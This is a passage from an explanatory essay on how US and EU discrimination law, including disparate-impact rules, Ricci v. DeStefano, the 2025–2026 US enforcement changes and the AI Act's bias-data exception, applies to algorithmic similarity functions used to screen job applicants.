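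A disparate impact claim relies on group totals, so Petra wouldn't need to compare herself with Owen. Suppose the career-break rule screens out 30% of female applicants and 5% of male ones. Women then pass at 74% of the men's rate (70% divided by 95%). The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, generally treat a rate below 80% of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact. American officials have been more willing to set numerical standards for groups than for pairs of individuals, and they also set them for groups in the settlement over Facebook's housing advertisements.

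An employer that finds such a disparity may want to correct the similarity function, for example by adjusting scores, as the university did when it added 150 points to Bea's and Bob's. The same 1991 Act forbids American employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or to use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Matching people by their rank within each racial group, as Lahoti and colleagues do, would probably break this rule too if an employer used the matches to select people, because it treats the same raw score differently depending on the applicant's race.

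Universities now face a similar limit. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against the admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, which had considered applicants' race. Admissions officers may still give weight to an applicant's account of how race affected her life, if they connect it to her courage, determination or some other quality. They have to judge her as an individual, based on her experiences. An essay about overcoming discrimination can therefore make two applicants count as more similar, but the university can't give a fixed bonus to everyone in a racial group.

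Changing a result after seeing who benefits is risky even when the employer gives nobody extra points. When the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, held an exam for promotion to lieutenant, 25 of 43 white candidates (58%), 6 of 19 black candidates (32%) and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates (20%) passed. All ten candidates eligible for immediate promotion were white. The city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit, so it threw out the results of this exam and a similar one for captains. Firefighters who had done well then sued for disparate treatment.

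In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled for firefighters who sued New Haven for discarding the results of a promotion exam because of racial disparities in the scores. The Court held that an employer may take such a step only if it has a strong basis in evidence for believing that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact, and that a statistical gap alone isn't enough. But the Court also said employers may consider beforehand how to design a test that gives people of every race a fair opportunity. A designer who revises a similarity function before anyone applies is therefore in a much better legal position than one who revises it after seeing the shortlist.

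Some methods use a protected attribute only while learning the function. EXPLORE used sex to label pairs and to find the direction to remove, but the finished distance treats two people alike if their remaining features match. This looks closer to designing a fair test than to adding points to some people's scores. The Office of Legal Counsel takes a stricter view. It argues that even race-neutral steps are intentional discrimination if their purpose is to change the racial balance. One authority it cites is a dissent from the Supreme Court's 2024 refusal to hear a challenge to a school's race-neutral admissions policy, so this isn't settled law. An employer that trains a function to narrow a gap between groups has to consider both positions.

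### American enforcement since 2025

In April 2025 President Trump issued an executive order against disparate-impact liability. The order directed federal agencies to give such cases low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, then dropped disparate-impact theory from their civil rights work.

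In December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded parts of its regulations under Title VI, which covers organisations that receive federal money, on the ground that the statute bans only intentional discrimination. The Education Department took the same position on school policies in July 2026, as ABC News reported in *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). In August the Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

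The most important document for hiring is the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of 9 June 2026, which concludes that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers to make race-based decisions. The opinion would require an employer to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and would presume that aptitude tests and similar requirements are job-related. On this reading, Petra's employer would need little more than a plausible reason for penalising career breaks.

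The opinion has a point about incentives, since New Haven did throw out an exam because of the race of those who passed. But its main quotation on that point comes from Justice Scalia's solo concurrence in *Ricci*. The opinion also accepts that Congress acquiesced in disparate-impact liability in 1991. It isn't a court ruling and, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out, it binds only the EEOC. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) adds that the opinion doesn't amend Title VII or end private lawsuits or state-law claims. Petra could therefore still sue over the career-break rule, but she shouldn't expect federal help.

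She may also have less evidence to work with. In July 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending a 60-year-old requirement that larger employers report how many men, women and members of each racial group work in ten broad job categories. Greene (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*, quotes the EEOC's argument that the data are unnecessary for enforcement and may promote discrimination. That month the OPM, which oversees federal hiring, issued an interim rule that removed the Uniform Guidelines from its own regulations but kept the requirement that selection methods be job-related.

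In October, the EEOC sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its version of those guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, but it did not appear to have completed the withdrawal by early December. Withdrawal would remove the 80% rule of thumb as EEOC guidance, but courts could still consider statistical disparities under the statute.

Burrows (2026), a former chair of the commission, thinks this is the wrong time to retreat from disparate-impact law. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, she argues that automated screening can reject qualified people for reasons that not even the employer can explain. She sees disparate-impact law as one of the few existing ways to ask whether a screening tool measures what the job requires. That question is especially relevant to learned similarity functions, because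 an algorithm can weight a career break heavily without anyone intending to disadvantage women.

### Sensitive data in Europe

In Europe, data protection law may be the first obstacle to a corrected function. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of especially sensitive data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age aren't in that category, so Petra's employer could usually record her sex more easily than her ethnicity, although the regulation's ordinary rules would still apply.

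The EU's 2024 AI Act makes an exception for finding and correcting bias in high-risk AI systems, which include most software for screening job applicants or scoring borrowers. The Act's original text lets the supplier of such a system use sensitive data where this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. The supplier has to restrict access to the data, not share them with other parties, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

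The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, the National Law Review reported that month. It postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. In its draft, the European Commission also proposed extending the exception to companies that only use AI systems and to systems that aren't high-risk. It also proposed relaxing "strictly necessary" to "necessary", which data protection authorities opposed.

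Under either wording, the exception concerns the use of data, and discrimination law still governs how an employer treats applicants. A supplier could use ethnicity to find out that its distance function places equally qualified people from two groups far apart, then change the weights for everyone. A function that uses each new applicant's ethnicity to add points fits the exception badly, because the supplier would have to keep collecting the data it is supposed to delete.

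Direct discrimination is also hard to justify in Europe. The Court of Justice has allowed limited preferences for an under-represented sex, but it distrusts automatic ones. In 1995 it rejected a rule in the German state of Bremen that always preferred a woman to an equally qualified man where women were under-represented. Two years later it accepted a similar rule from another German state because that rule let a man win if reasons specific to him outweighed the preference, so no formula settled the outcome in advance.

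### What a formula can still do in court

Case-by-case judgment has drawbacks too. For decades the Eleventh Circuit applied conflicting standards, so the strength of a claim could depend on which precedent the judges chose. With a fixed public function, applicants and managers would know in advance what counts, and the same weights would apply to everyone. Petra could have seen before applying that her employer treated 14 months out of work as being as large a difference as seven years of experience.

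She could also have challenged that weight directly. A disparate-impact claimant normally has to identify the particular practice that causes the disparity, and a published weight is a very specific one. If the employer had compared applicants by neural-network embeddings instead, she might have had to rely on an exception in the 1991 Act for decision processes whose parts can't be separated.

Announcing a rule and applying it equally don't make it lawful, though. Duke Power told applicants about its diploma requirement and applied it to black and white applicants alike, but the requirement was still unlawful. Publishing a similarity function makes a bad weight easier to find, but someone still has to show that the weight is bad.

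A learned function can also serve as evidence without being the rule. Petra's lawyer could use one to search 5,000 applications for the ten men whose records were most like hers, and a judge could then decide whether the remaining differences were material. This would help claimants, who often don't know who else applied. An error in the distances would do limited damage, because evidence at the first step of *McDonnell Douglas* only creates a presumption, and the employer can explain why a supposed match isn't one. Using the function this way would fit what Wachter and colleagues want, which is a more regular procedure for identifying and assessing automated discrimination that leaves the interpretation to judges.

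The court would need to know how the distances were set. If an algorithm had learned them from the employer's past interview decisions, and those decisions had penalised mothers, it would place women with career breaks far from men like Owen. A search for comparable men would then return the wrong ones, and the employer could use the results of its own past discrimination as proof that nobody comparable had been treated better.

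Testing a system for bias differs legally from deciding about people. An auditor can change "female" to "male" in a copy of Petra's record and see whether her chance of an interview changes. The test uses her sex, but no applicant gains or loses a job because of it. The AI Act's exception and the Supreme Court's remarks in *Ricci* about designing tests in advance both leave room for this kind of audit. American lenders have less freedom, because a federal regulation generally bars them from asking applicants about their race or sex, with exceptions such as some mortgage reporting and self-testing.

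The distinction gets harder to maintain once the test finds something. If the employer removes the career-break penalty for all future applicants because it doesn't predict who does the job well, its reason has nothing to do with anyone's sex. If it removes the penalty because too few women reached this year's shortlist, it is much closer to New Haven's position. Keeping the penalty is also risky, because the test results could become evidence in a private lawsuit. Bloomberg Government reported in June 2026 that the Justice Department's opinion could complicate employers' decisions about whether to keep testing. An employer that stops testing avoids creating that evidence, but the penalty stays in the formula and people like Petra keep missing interviews because of it.
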